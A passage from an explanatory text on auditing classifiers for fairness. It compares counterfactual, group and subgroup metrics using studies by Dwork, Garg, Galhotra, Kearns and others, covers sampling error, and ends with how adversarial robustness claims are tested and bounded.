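A strict threshold will usually break the condition that two applicants' chances of a loan differ by no more than the distance between them. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, and two applicants who are 0.02 apart score 0.49 and 0.51. Their scores satisfy the condition, but one applicant has no chance of a loan and the other is certain to get one. Dwork and colleagues used probabilities partly to make the condition possible to meet. They also used an average, because a lender could meet the condition by giving everybody the same chance. Among the classifiers that satisfy the condition for every pair, they choose the one with the lowest expected loss to the lender.

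The main practical difficulty is deciding how far apart two people are, such as a nurse with a short credit history and a builder with a long one. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying a distance measure was among the most challenging parts of their proposal. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the measure, and wanted it to be public.

Individual fairness doesn't guarantee equal approval rates for real groups, either. Dwork and colleagues proved that it implies approximately equal rates only when the distance between the groups is small. This distance is the average gap between partners when each member of group A is matched with a member of group B to make that average as small as possible. If it is 0.03, the approval rates can differ by at most 3 points, but if it is 0.3, they may differ by up to 30 points with every pair still within its limit.

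### Signed and absolute differences

Counterfactual pairs come already matched, and this gives a simple relationship between the metrics. For any set of pairs,

∣average disparity∣ ≤ absolute gap ≤ largest gap.

The average disparity equals the average absolute gap in size only if all the differences point the same way, and the average absolute gap equals the largest gap only if all the differences are the same size. Because the average disparity can't exceed the largest gap, it must be small whenever the largest gap is. But an average disparity of zero doesn't guarantee a small absolute gap, since differences in opposite directions cancel out, as lender X's 50 flips in each direction did.

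An absolute gap can't show which group does worse, so Czarnowska and colleagues advise using at least one signed metric. They reviewed 146 papers and compared 15 metrics that could handle more than two groups, only two of which kept the sign of the gap. All the counterfactual metrics in their review used scores, while 13 of the 16 group metrics used labels.

An auditor can't always tell from a metric's name whether it keeps the sign of a difference. "Counterfactual token fairness" originally referred to an absolute gap, but Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) use it for a signed mean in *Lost in Moderation*. They tested five commercial services that detect hate speech, subtracting the score for a marginalised group from the score for a dominant one. A negative result means that the service treats mentions of the marginalised group as more hateful. The mean was −0.24 for "gay" but only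 −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. For Latinx people, most of the results were positive. An absolute gap would not have distinguished the bias against gay people from the bias in favour of Latinx people.

### A rule for every comment, measured by a mean

Counterfactual token fairness comes from Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They swapped identity words such as "gay", "straight", "Muslim" and "Christian" in online comments, and called a classifier fair if

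∣*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)∣ ≤ *ε* for every comment *x* and every swapped version *x*′,

where *ε* is a stated tolerance. The definition is a worst-case one at both levels, since a single swap in a single comment can break it.

However, they measured the average absolute difference over all the swaps for each comment, then averaged those values over the comments. This average can't show that the classifier meets the definition for any particular *ε*.

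The classifiers were small neural networks trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. The ordinary one had a mean absolute gap of 0.140 on non-toxic comments from another forum. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, a gap of 0.96, which is nearly seven times the mean.

Garg and colleagues tried three remedies. Blindness replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. Logit pairing adds a training penalty for the average difference between the raw outputs for a comment and its swapped version. They used 35 of the identity words in training and held others back for testing. The table gives the mean gaps on non-toxic comments and the toxicity scores for the two sentences, with logit pairing at its strongest setting.

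| Classifier | Gap, training words | Gap, held-out words | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness satisfies the strict definition for the 35 training words because the classifier can't tell them apart. Here it does so by wrongly labeling both sentences toxic. The guarantee covers only swaps among those words, and blindness does almost nothing for the held-out ones. "Christian" was held out, and "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 while "Some people are Muslim" scored 0.61.

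Logit pairing did better, but its average gap of 0.002 still allows large gaps on individual swaps. If every comment has the same number of swaps, the average would be the same if one swap in every 500 changed the score from 0 to 1 and the rest had no effect. The average does limit how common large gaps are. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.4% of the swaps can change the score by 0.5 or more, compared with at most 28% for the ordinary classifier.

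A reasonable argument for measuring a mean here is that some swaps should change the score. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals. A rule that covers every swap would require equal scores even in these cases, whereas a few of them have little effect on a mean. But the training penalty pushed the scores together in these cases too. The strongest version of logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and 27 of those had an asymmetric counterfactual.

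Results on the group metrics were more mixed. Garg and colleagues compared accuracy on comments that mention different identities, averaging the absolute differences over all pairs of identity words. With the strongest logit pairing, the gap on non-toxic comments fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the gap on toxic comments rose from 0.082 to 0.112, so treating swapped versions of a comment alike didn't make the classifier equally good at catching abuse that mentions each group.

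### Four impressions of one classifier

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, applied several metrics to the same kind of test. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, such as Reddit, and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. They ran a toxicity classifier on every version. In the table, *x*<sub>*n*</sub> is the comment *x* with the name *n* in it.

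| Metric | Formula | Result for toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreSens, one value for each name | E<sub>*x*</sub>[ *s*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>) − *s*(*x*) ] | About −0.02 to +0.03 on Reddit |
| ScoreDev | E<sub>*x*</sub>[ standard deviation of *s*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>) over names ] | 0.022 to 0.025 |
| ScoreRange | E<sub>*x*</sub>[ max<sub>*n*</sub> *s*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>) − min<sub>*n*</sub> *s*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>) ] | 0.103 to 0.118 |
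| LabelDist | E<sub>*n*</sub>[ Jaccard distance between the comments labelled toxic before and after the swap ] | 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold |

ScoreSens is a signed average disparity for one name, although Prabhakaran and colleagues use the term for an absolute difference elsewhere in the paper. The classifier looks fairly stable on this metric because even the worst names move the average score by only about 3 points out of 100.

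ScoreRange finds the difference between the highest and lowest toxicity scores that a comment gets with different names, then averages these differences over comments. On Reddit it was 0.107. Averaging each name's effect over comments first, and then comparing names, gives a range of only about 0.05, from −0.02 to +0.03. Part of a name's effect must therefore depend on the comment, so a list of "bad names" could not fully describe it. The difference can be even larger for individual comments: "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69.

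ScoreRange also tends to grow with the number of names tested. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about three standard deviations with ten names and five with a hundred. ScoreDev doesn't grow this way, so it is better for comparing studies with name lists of different lengths.

LabelDist looks much more alarming. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret it as suggesting that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could flip when a name replaces the pronoun. Small changes in score can flip this many labels if many comments lie near the threshold. The percentage also depends on the denominator, since Jaccard distance divides the number of comments that change label by the number labelled toxic in at least one of the two versions.

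Suppose a classifier labels 100 out of 1,000 comments toxic. After the swap, 20 of them lose the label and 20 others gain it. The Jaccard distance is 40 out of 120, or 33%. Only 20% of the original toxic labels have flipped, the flip rate over all the comments is 4%, and the share of comments labelled toxic hasn't changed. LabelDist is useful to a moderator who wants to know how much to trust a toxic label, but greatly overstates how often an ordinary comment changes label.

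The threshold also affects the result. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, long the standard toxicity classifier, which its owner is closing at the end of 2026. Researchers often set their own thresholds with little justification or documentation, and Perspective's scores didn't correspond to any measurable quantity, such as how severe a comment was. A shift of 0.03 in such a score is hard to interpret without knowing which labels it would change.

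Some name swaps change a sentence's meaning, as with Garg and colleagues' asymmetric counterfactuals. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should get very different scores. ScoreRange is especially sensitive to such swaps because it uses only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names for each comment. A single name that changes the meaning can therefore set the whole range, whereas an average would give it the same weight as every other name.

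## What can an average disparity hide?

The group label decided 100 of Lender X's 1,000 applications, but the average disparity was zero because the flips in the two directions cancelled out. An average can also hide serious harm to a small subgroup if the auditor combines that subgroup with many people the model treats well. A lender can also approve the same share of two groups while judging them by completely different rules.

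*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gives an example of a bank that approves two invented races, green and purple, at the same rate but by different rules. The bank approves the 30% of green applicants who have the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants. Saving more therefore improves a green applicant's chances but not a purple applicant's. If the two groups are equally well off, the purple borrowers will also have less in savings, on average, than the green borrowers, so they may default more often. The bank could then cite those defaults as a reason to lend less to purple applicants.

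### Changing only the protected attribute

Galhotra and colleagues compared two measures for programs that make yes-or-no decisions. The group discrimination score is the highest group approval rate minus the lowest. If a program approves 65% of purple applicants and 23% of green ones, its group score is 42%. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which changing only the protected attribute can change the decision. With two groups, this is the flip rate, and with more than two, an input counts if any other group label would flip its decision.

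Their tool, Themis, estimates both scores by generating inputs. The auditor supplies the program, a list of its input fields with their possible values, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error, but doesn't need to know which decisions are correct. For the group score, Themis sets the protected attribute to each value in turn, fills in the other fields at random, and records how often the program approves. For the causal score, it generates an application, tries the other values of the protected attribute, and counts the application as soon as one of them changes the decision.

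After a minimum number of tests, Themis stops when

*z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*) < *ε*,

where *p* is the share of approvals or flips so far, *r* is the number of tests, *ε* is the acceptable margin, and *z* depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). If the program approves half of the applications, a margin of 5 points at 99% confidence takes about 660 tests.

This rule is unreliable for rare flips. If no flip has appeared by the minimum number of tests, both *p* and the calculated margin are zero, so Themis stops. An auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a flip to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of inputs flip.

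An auditor can also test several attributes together, such as race and age. Adding an attribute to the set can't lower either score, so once Themis finds a set whose score is above a chosen limit, it can skip every larger set that contains that one. In the study's experiments, this typically reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 151 for the group score and 26 for the causal score.

### Twenty classifiers, and one that balanced its flips

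Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 classifiers trained on two public datasets. One contains census records for about 45,000 people, and the classifiers predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The other contains 1,000 credit records, which the classifiers labeled good or bad. Twelve classifiers used methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender, and the other eight used standard methods. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

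| Classifier | Data | Attribute tested | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained to be fair by gender | Census | Gender | 0.52 | 11.27 |
| The same tree | Census | Race | 36.55 | 38.40 |
| Standard logistic regression | Census | Race | 0.02 | 2.80 |
| Naive Bayes trained to be fair by race | Census | Gender | 35.20 | 34.50 |
| Logistic regression trained to be fair by race | Census | Gender | 8.90 | 7.20 |
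| Standard logistic regression | Credit | Gender | 3.94 | 2.41 |

The first row is the study's clearest case of cancellation. By its group score, the decision tree treats men and women almost equally. But changing only the gender flips its prediction for 11.27% of inputs, so about 5.9% must flip in favour of one gender and 5.4% in favour of the other. A decision tree sorts inputs into branches, so it could produce this pattern by favouring men in one branch and women in another. The training method limited the influence of gender at each branching but didn't prevent this cancellation. Galhotra and colleagues reimplemented the method because the original code wasn't available, and checked that its results were consistent with the published ones.

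Fairness training for one attribute also didn't protect the other. The tree trained to be fair by gender had a causal score of 38.40% for race, and the naive Bayes classifier trained to be fair by race scored 34.50% for gender. None of the eight standard classifiers scored above 2.80% for either attribute.

These percentages describe invented applicants, not real ones. Themis fills in each field independently, so it can create an 18-year-old with a doctorate, and a classifier may behave oddly on combinations missing from its training data. Galhotra and colleagues call the same scores "apparent discrimination" when they are computed on a realistic set of inputs. Themis can calculate these scores if the auditor supplies the inputs, but the study didn't test this feature. The tree's 11.27% therefore shows that many flips can cancel out, but not how many real people they would affect.

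Some of the study's most alarming numbers also come from changing several attributes at once. The tree's prediction could flip for 77.2% of inputs when gender, marital status and race were all allowed to change. For one standard classifier, changing country of birth and race could flip 98.1% of predictions, although changing race alone flipped only 0.05%. Galhotra and colleagues suggest that classifiers can look fair overall while discriminating severely within some groups. But the data include dozens of countries, and each extra combination gives a prediction another chance to flip. A score of 98.1% means that almost every input has at least one combination of country and race that changes the result. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a typical change of country and race would change it.

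### Why the group score can't exceed the causal score

When every combination of attributes is equally common, the group score can't be larger than the causal score. To prove this, write *u* for everything in an application except the protected attribute, and *f*(*a*, *u*) for the decision when the applicant belongs to group *a*, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let *h* be the group with the highest approval rate and *l* the group with the lowest. Because all combinations are equally common, *u* has the same distribution in both groups, and we can compare them application by application:

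group score = E[ *f*(*h*, *u*) ] − E[ *f*(*l*, *u*) ] = E[ *f*(*h*, *u*) − *f*(*l*, *u*) ] ≤ E[ ∣*f*(*h*, *u*) − *f*(*l*, *u*)∣ ].

The last step uses the triangle inequality, by which a sum can't be larger than the sum of its terms' absolute values. The final expression is the share of applications that get different decisions under *h* and *l*. Every such application also counts towards the causal score, which includes flips between any two groups, so the causal score is at least as large.

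Seven pairs of scores in the study break this rule, including the last three in the table, but none by more than 1.7 points. Since Themis tests every combination equally, these violations must be estimation errors. It draws separate random inputs for each group and for the causal score, so the errors don't cancel. In another of the study's experiments, Galhotra and colleagues allowed a margin of 5 points at 99% confidence. Even with that margin here, chance would be unlikely to explain the 10.75-point difference between the decision tree's two scores.

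The inequality can fail for real applicants because *u* usually differs between groups. Suppose a lender looks only at savings and approves 40% of applicants over 40 and 30% of younger ones because the older applicants have saved more. Changing the age on an application never changes the decision, so the causal score is zero, but the group score is 10%. So neither a low causal score nor equal approval rates in a real population guarantees the other.

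### Equal rates from different rules

The bank that chose its purple customers at random has a group score of zero but a high flip rate. Suppose an auditor resubmits every green application with the label "purple". The 30% with the most savings, who were certain of approval, now have a 70% chance of refusal, and the rest, who were certain of refusal, now have a 30% chance of approval. The expected flip rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

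This number alone doesn't prove that the label matters, because the bank's treatment of purple applicants is random. If the auditor submits the same purple application twice, the two decisions will also differ 42% of the time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give a formula that separates the two effects. If an application has a chance *p*<sub>A</sub> of approval under one label and *p*<sub>B</sub> under the other, the chance that one decision under each label will differ is

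½[ 2*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + 2*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) ] + (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)².

The expression in square brackets adds the chances that two decisions under the *same* label would differ. For the bank, these chances are 42% for purple and zero for green, so randomness accounts for half their sum, or 21 points. The other 21 points are the average squared difference, which is the effect of the label.

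An auditor who measured only how often resubmitting a purple application changed the decision would get 42%, the same as the flip rate, and could wrongly conclude that the label had no effect. Testing whether the flips favour one group would also show no effect, because the effects on rich and poor savers cancel. The auditor could detect the label's effect by submitting each application many times under both labels. Each application's chance of approval would be about 30% under "purple", but either 0 or 100% under "green".

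The effect of the label enters the formula as a square, so a label that changes the chance of approval by 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a language model ten times on each of 16 invented medical cases without changing anything, and 8.7% of the pairs of repeated decisions differed. A 1-point increase would be hard to notice on top of that variation.

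### Fairness gerrymandering

An auditor who compares men with women, and then Black applicants with white applicants, can miss discrimination against Black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* with a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. If the four subgroups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but 0% for Black women and white men.

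| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing applicants by race alone or gender alone shows no disparity, even though race and gender together determine every decision. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", which they note can be unintentional. Here, changing an applicant's gender always flips the decision, but changing it from male to female hurts Black applicants and helps white ones, so the effects cancel out in the average. An auditor who can run counterfactual pairs will find the problem immediately, but one who has only a record of past decisions needs to compare the four subgroups.

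An average can also hide harm to a subgroup because the subgroup is small. Suppose a lender approves 50% of 1,000 men and 50% of 960 women under 70, but only 10% of 40 older women. Its overall approval rate for women is 48.4%, just 1.6 percentage points below the rate for men. Young and Matthews cite Buolamwini and Gebru's well-known audit of commercial systems that predict gender from photographs, which found error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

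Checking more subgroups is an obvious remedy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 of them. Nor can an auditor demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup consisting of the people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule about protected attributes can define, and require

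(subgroup's share of the population) × ∣overall approval rate − subgroup's approval rate∣ ≤ *γ*

for each of them, where *γ* is a chosen tolerance. They use the same form for false positive rates, the share of true negatives that the classifier wrongly labels positive.

Weighting by size makes the requirement possible to check, since a sample contains too little information about tiny groups. But it also brings back some of the dilution. The 40 older women make up 2% of the lender's applicants, and their approval rate is 39.2 points below the overall rate of 49.2%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.008, twice the value for women as a whole. The measure therefore does point to the right subgroup, but the lender would still pass if the tolerance were 0.01.

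Finding the worst subgroup can be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that the task is equivalent to a learning problem that no known method solves both quickly and reliably, even when simple rules define the subgroups. In practice, they search with ordinary learning methods such as linear regression. Finding a badly treated subgroup proves a violation, but a failed search doesn't prove the classifier is fair, just as a failed attack doesn't prove it is robust.

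The problem also appears in real data. In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on four datasets about crime, law students, school performance and income. They equalised false positive rates across groups defined by one attribute at a time, then searched for subgroups that were treated worse, and often found substantial violations. Training classifiers to treat the subgroups equally can reduce accuracy. In the 2017 study, a classifier that predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high violent crime was wrong about 12% of the time when the largest weighted violation was 0.025, and about 21% of the time when there was none. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The researchers measured fairness and accuracy on the training data, so the results on new communities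 could be worse.

In *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019) searched data from a tool that predicts reoffending in Broward County, Florida, for the people most severely affected. African-American defendants with little criminal history were three times as likely to get a high-risk label for violent crime as similar defendants of other races. Which defendants count as similar depends on the features the auditor compares, so someone could dispute the figure by arguing that a relevant feature was missing. In three other datasets, they also found that classifiers repaired to be fair on average still discriminated against smaller subgroups.

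Auditors should still compare the broad groups when they compare subgroups. If every subgroup has exactly the same approval rate, the broad groups do too, but auditors usually skip subgroups with too few people to measure. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) points out that the skipped subgroups can together create a large disparity between the broad groups. A check of women as a whole includes the small subgroups of women that the auditor couldn't measure separately.

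### Equal error rates on the comments people happened to write

Auditors often compare how accurate a classifier is for each group, rather than its approval rates. For a toxicity classifier, they might check that it catches the same share of abusive comments about each group and clears the same share of harmless ones. This criterion is called equality of odds. As Garg and colleagues point out, a classifier can meet it perfectly and still give the wrong answer whenever someone swaps the identity words in a comment.

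Suppose that every comment about Muslims in the test data concerns holidays and every comment about Christians concerns schools. A classifier could label all of these correctly, scoring 100% accuracy for both groups, and still mislabel every comment about Muslims and schools. An auditor would have no reason to worry until such comments appeared, perhaps after a news story about a Muslim school. Equal error rates on the test data therefore do not limit how often the classifier errs when the same identity words appear in other contexts.

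A classifier that ignores identity words gives the same label to both members of every counterfactual pair, but it can still be less accurate for one group than for another. If comments about Muslims discuss holidays and comments about Christians discuss schools, a classifier that is right about holidays and wrong about schools will be accurate only for the comments about Muslims. Garg and colleagues found a milder disparity in a classifier they trained with a placeholder for identity words. The share of toxic comments it caught differed between groups by an average of 11.4 points, compared with 8.2 for the ordinary classifier.

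### Gaps that come from chance

A small sample can hide a real disparity. If an auditor samples 100 people from each of two groups whose true approval rates are 45% and 55%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level will miss this 10-point gap roughly 70% of the time.

Chance also widens the gap between the highest and lowest of many rates, most of all when the true rates are near 50%. If a lender's true approval rate is 50% for each of ten groups, and an auditor samples 100 people from each, every observed rate has a standard error of 5 points. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) lists the expected range of ten values from a bell curve as 3.078 standard deviations, so the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 15 points on average, compared with 9 points in the earlier example with a true rate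 of 90%. If the auditor divides the same 1,000 people into two groups of 500 instead, the expected gap is only 2.5 points.

An auditor who compares the largest gap by language with the largest gap by age may therefore just be finding out which attribute has more categories. To correct this upward bias, Lum and colleagues use the variance between groups. For *K* groups,

expected variance of the observed rates = variance of the true rates + (1/*K*) Σ *σ*<sub>*k*</sub>²,

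where *σ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the standard error of group *k*'s rate. The auditor can estimate the last term from the data and subtract it. With ten groups of 100 and rates near 50%, it is about 25 squared points. If the observed rates have a variance of 34, the corrected variance is 9, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points rather than 5.8.

A common way to calculate a margin of error for this estimate is the bootstrap, in which the auditor repeatedly draws new samples from the original data and recalculates the result. Each new sample adds random variation to what is already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice as much from each bootstrap result. They tested this "double-corrected" estimate in simulations with 100 groups of 50 people and a true rate of 80% in every group. A 95% interval should contain the true variance, here zero, about 95% of the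 time. The uncorrected and single-corrected intervals never contained it, while the double-corrected intervals contained it 99.7% of the time.

This correction made the significant differences disappear on one real dataset, the census data that Galhotra and colleagues had also used. Lum and colleagues compared how often a model correctly identified high earners of different races and ages. The oldest age group, people over 85, made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The data therefore can't show whether the model treats the groups equally.

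### Audits from 2026

Young and Matthews' emergency triage study includes another example of a reassuring average. In the counterfactual pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1's changes in urgency level mostly went against women. Yet its urgency levels were almost equally well calibrated for the two genders, meaning that the same level corresponded to nearly the same rate of hospital admission for women and men. The calibration gap was only 0.013, so an auditor who relied on calibration would have missed this pattern.

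Morla and colleagues tested four language models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found that two measures of disparity disagreed in both directions. They gave each invented profile six names, chosen to suggest different combinations of race and gender, and collected 7,909 decisions. They measured the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile, and tested whether some groups had consistently higher mean scores than others.

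The researchers compared the spread across six names with the range they would expect from six repeated runs on an identical input. In an earlier draft, they had compared it with the difference between two such runs, found it about 2.4 times as large, and taken this as evidence of substantial disparity. They changed the comparison because a range of six values is, on average, 2.25 times as large as a range of two, even if the names have no effect.

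With this correction, two of the tests on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B still showed unusually wide spreads, but no group was consistently ahead. Morla and colleagues give these two results little weight because their estimates of the model's random variation were unstable. In four hiring tests, by contrast, the spreads were no wider than chance would produce, but names suggesting white men consistently received the lowest scores. The effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 of a standard deviation of the random variation between runs, too small to stand out in any one profile but visible in the average.

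*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar split outside fairness testing. In one version of its test, adding an influence to the prompt flipped many of the models' individual choices but almost never reversed the overall result. The researchers count flips towards the intended choice separately from flips away from it. This keeps opposite flips from cancelling out, and a reader who knows both counts can work out the total and the difference.

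Averaged individual estimates sometimes match the group disparity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how much sex-related information raised or lowered each person's score in a classifier trained on the same census data. On average, this information raised scores for the favoured sex by 7.49 points and lowered them for the other by 7.95, a gap of 15.44 points. The gap in favourable decision rates was similar, at 17 points. The paper treats this match as evidence that its individual estimates reflect the group disparity. However, the averages could be the same if the information lowered some scores in the favoured group and raised others by more, so the match doesn't rule out opposing effects that partly cancel within either group.

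## What does finding, or failing to find, one failing example show?

A single failing example can reveal a failure that an average hides, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose an auditor finds a loan application that a lender's model approves with the title "Mr" and refuses with "Ms". The title decided this application, even if the model treats everyone else fairly, and the lender can confirm this by running both versions again, unless the model's output varies randomly. The example also helps the lender look for the cause. Its staff can change the applicant's income, job and loan amount one at a time and see when the decision stops depending on the title. If it depends on the title only for part-time workers, they can check those workers' training records.

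One example doesn't show how often changing an applicant's gender changes the decision, how far the score moved or whether such changes usually hurt women or men. The flip may be the only one in a million applications. The score may have dropped from 0.51 to 0.49 or from 0.95 to 0.05, and the next flip may favour women. More examples from the same attack don't necessarily help, because they aren't a random sample of applications. The attack picks inputs that are likely to flip. If it starts only from approved men, every flip it finds will be a woman's refusal, even if just as many flips across all applications favour women.

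### Almost every model fails a wide enough search

Any classifier that uses both labels must switch from one to the other somewhere, so a large enough neighbourhood around any input contains a flip. Suppose each neighbour of an input has the same small chance *q* of flipping the label, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *m* neighbours flips it is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

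The table compares a model with *q* = 0.1% and one with *q* = 1%.

| Neighbours | Chance of a flip, *q* = 0.1% | Chance of a flip, *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

One model is ten times as likely as the other to flip on any given neighbour. An existence test, which checks only whether any neighbour flips, shows this difference clearly with 10 neighbours but not at all with 10,000. Real neighbours resemble one another, so their flips aren't independent. The chance of finding at least one flip therefore rises more slowly than it would if they were independent, but it still can't fall as the neighbourhood grows.

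The ordinary film review classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' study had reached this point, with beam search succeeding on at least 98% of reviews for each. Image classifiers reach it too. The public ranking RobustBench includes one network with standard training, which labels 94.78% of small photographs correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. A test this severe can rank models built to withstand it, but it would be useless for choosing between two ordinary networks, which requires a smaller neighbourhood or a measure of how common the failures are.

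### Pairs that deserve different labels

A flip is a failure only if both versions of the input should get the same label. Synonym lists often contain pairs that break this condition. "Cool" and "cold" are close in meaning when they describe the weather, but "a cool performance" is praise and "a cold performance" isn't. One such pair can make a sound model fail an existence test.

The problem is harder for asymmetric counterfactuals such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores for such pairs can harm the more vulnerable group. A website that enforced the requirement might leave the insult up.

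Their main remedy is to leave asymmetric pairs out of the test. Someone has to decide which pairs those are, and the answer depends on the task and on who will read the comments. As a rough substitute for judging every pair, Garg and colleagues measured harmless and toxic comments separately and concentrated on the harmless ones. They reasoned that when a comment attacks one group, the identity word may be the only thing that makes it toxic, so most swaps would make it harmless. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it mentions, though there are exceptions, such as when "black power" becomes "white power".

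The ordinary classifier's average gap was 0.241 on toxic comments and 0.140 on harmless ones. Some of the larger gap may therefore be correct behaviour, though we can't tell how much from the averages.

Garg and colleagues also tried applying their training penalty only to harmless comments, so that the classifier could still treat the two comments in a toxic pair differently. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned to represent the identity words in nearly the same way and could hardly tell them apart in any comment.

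Some swaps produce unlikely sentences. "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church", and a change in score may be due to the odd combination. Garg and colleagues limited their measurements to comments of at most ten words, where a swap is more likely to make sense. They also suggested changing related words together, so that "church" becomes "temple", but they didn't test this.

Reading the examples is slower but more reliable. An auditor who only wants to prove that a failure exists can read through the attack's flips until the first valid one. To report a rate, the auditor needs to have people judge a random sample of the flips and should adjust the rate for the share they reject.

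### A failed search is only as good as the search

An attack can fail because no allowed perturbation changes the model's label, because it searched in the wrong place, or because its code has a bug. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. If the model still labels 70% of images correctly under attack, its true robust accuracy is at most 70%, and a better attack could lower the measured figure to any value down to zero.

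After many claims of robustness didn't hold up, researchers learned that a failed attack doesn't prove a model is robust. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers had quickly shown most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change the input to increase the model's error fastest. Many defences made the gradient uninformative without removing the input changes that flip the model's answer, so the usual attacks failed and the model looked robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must withstand future attacks within the stated limits, as well as existing ones. It therefore recommends testing with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

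*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and reported the result for each, whether or not the attack worked. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), all thirteen failed. This doesn't prove that the techniques were worthless, because the 2020 paper aimed to check whether the original tests had been adequate. It says some of the techniques may improve robustness.

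*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a more recent defence also had very little robustness, and existing attack techniques were enough to show it. According to the paper, the attackers' code can also contain bugs. A bug that produces a false success is fairly easy to catch, since anyone can check whether the altered image is within the limits and gets the wrong label. A bug that makes an attack fail is harder to catch because there is no successful altered image to check.

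Standardised tests have made claims of robustness more reliable. Croce and colleagues rank models by their accuracy under a fixed set of attacks. They report that, for almost all the models in a large study, these attacks gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications had stated. They also invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

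In an April 2026 copy of the ranking, the best model labels 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly and 73.71% under attack. A well-known 2018 model scored 44.04% under attack and a leading 2021 model scored 66.56%, so models have improved, but the best one still mislabels more than a quarter of the images under attack. The second-ranked model scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

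*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 robust models from the ranking, the newest from 2024. It still gives the 75.28% figure, so it names a different model as the most robust. On two harder collections, the best robust accuracy was 44.78% for small photographs in 100 categories and 62.12% for the larger photographs of ImageNet, where the attacker could change each pixel only half as much. Both results come from the same method as the 75.28%, so they may also be too high.

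The robust ImageNet models were also less accurate on unaltered photographs, by an average of 8.5 percentage points, than standard networks of the same or a similar design. A company that expects few attacks could reasonably choose a standard network, despite its poor results in a worst-case test.

### What a proof adds

A formal proof bounds the same quantity from the other side. The program calculates a range that must contain the model's scores for every input in the neighbourhood, rather than searching for a flip. If the whole range lies on the correct side of the threshold, no attack within that neighbourhood can succeed.

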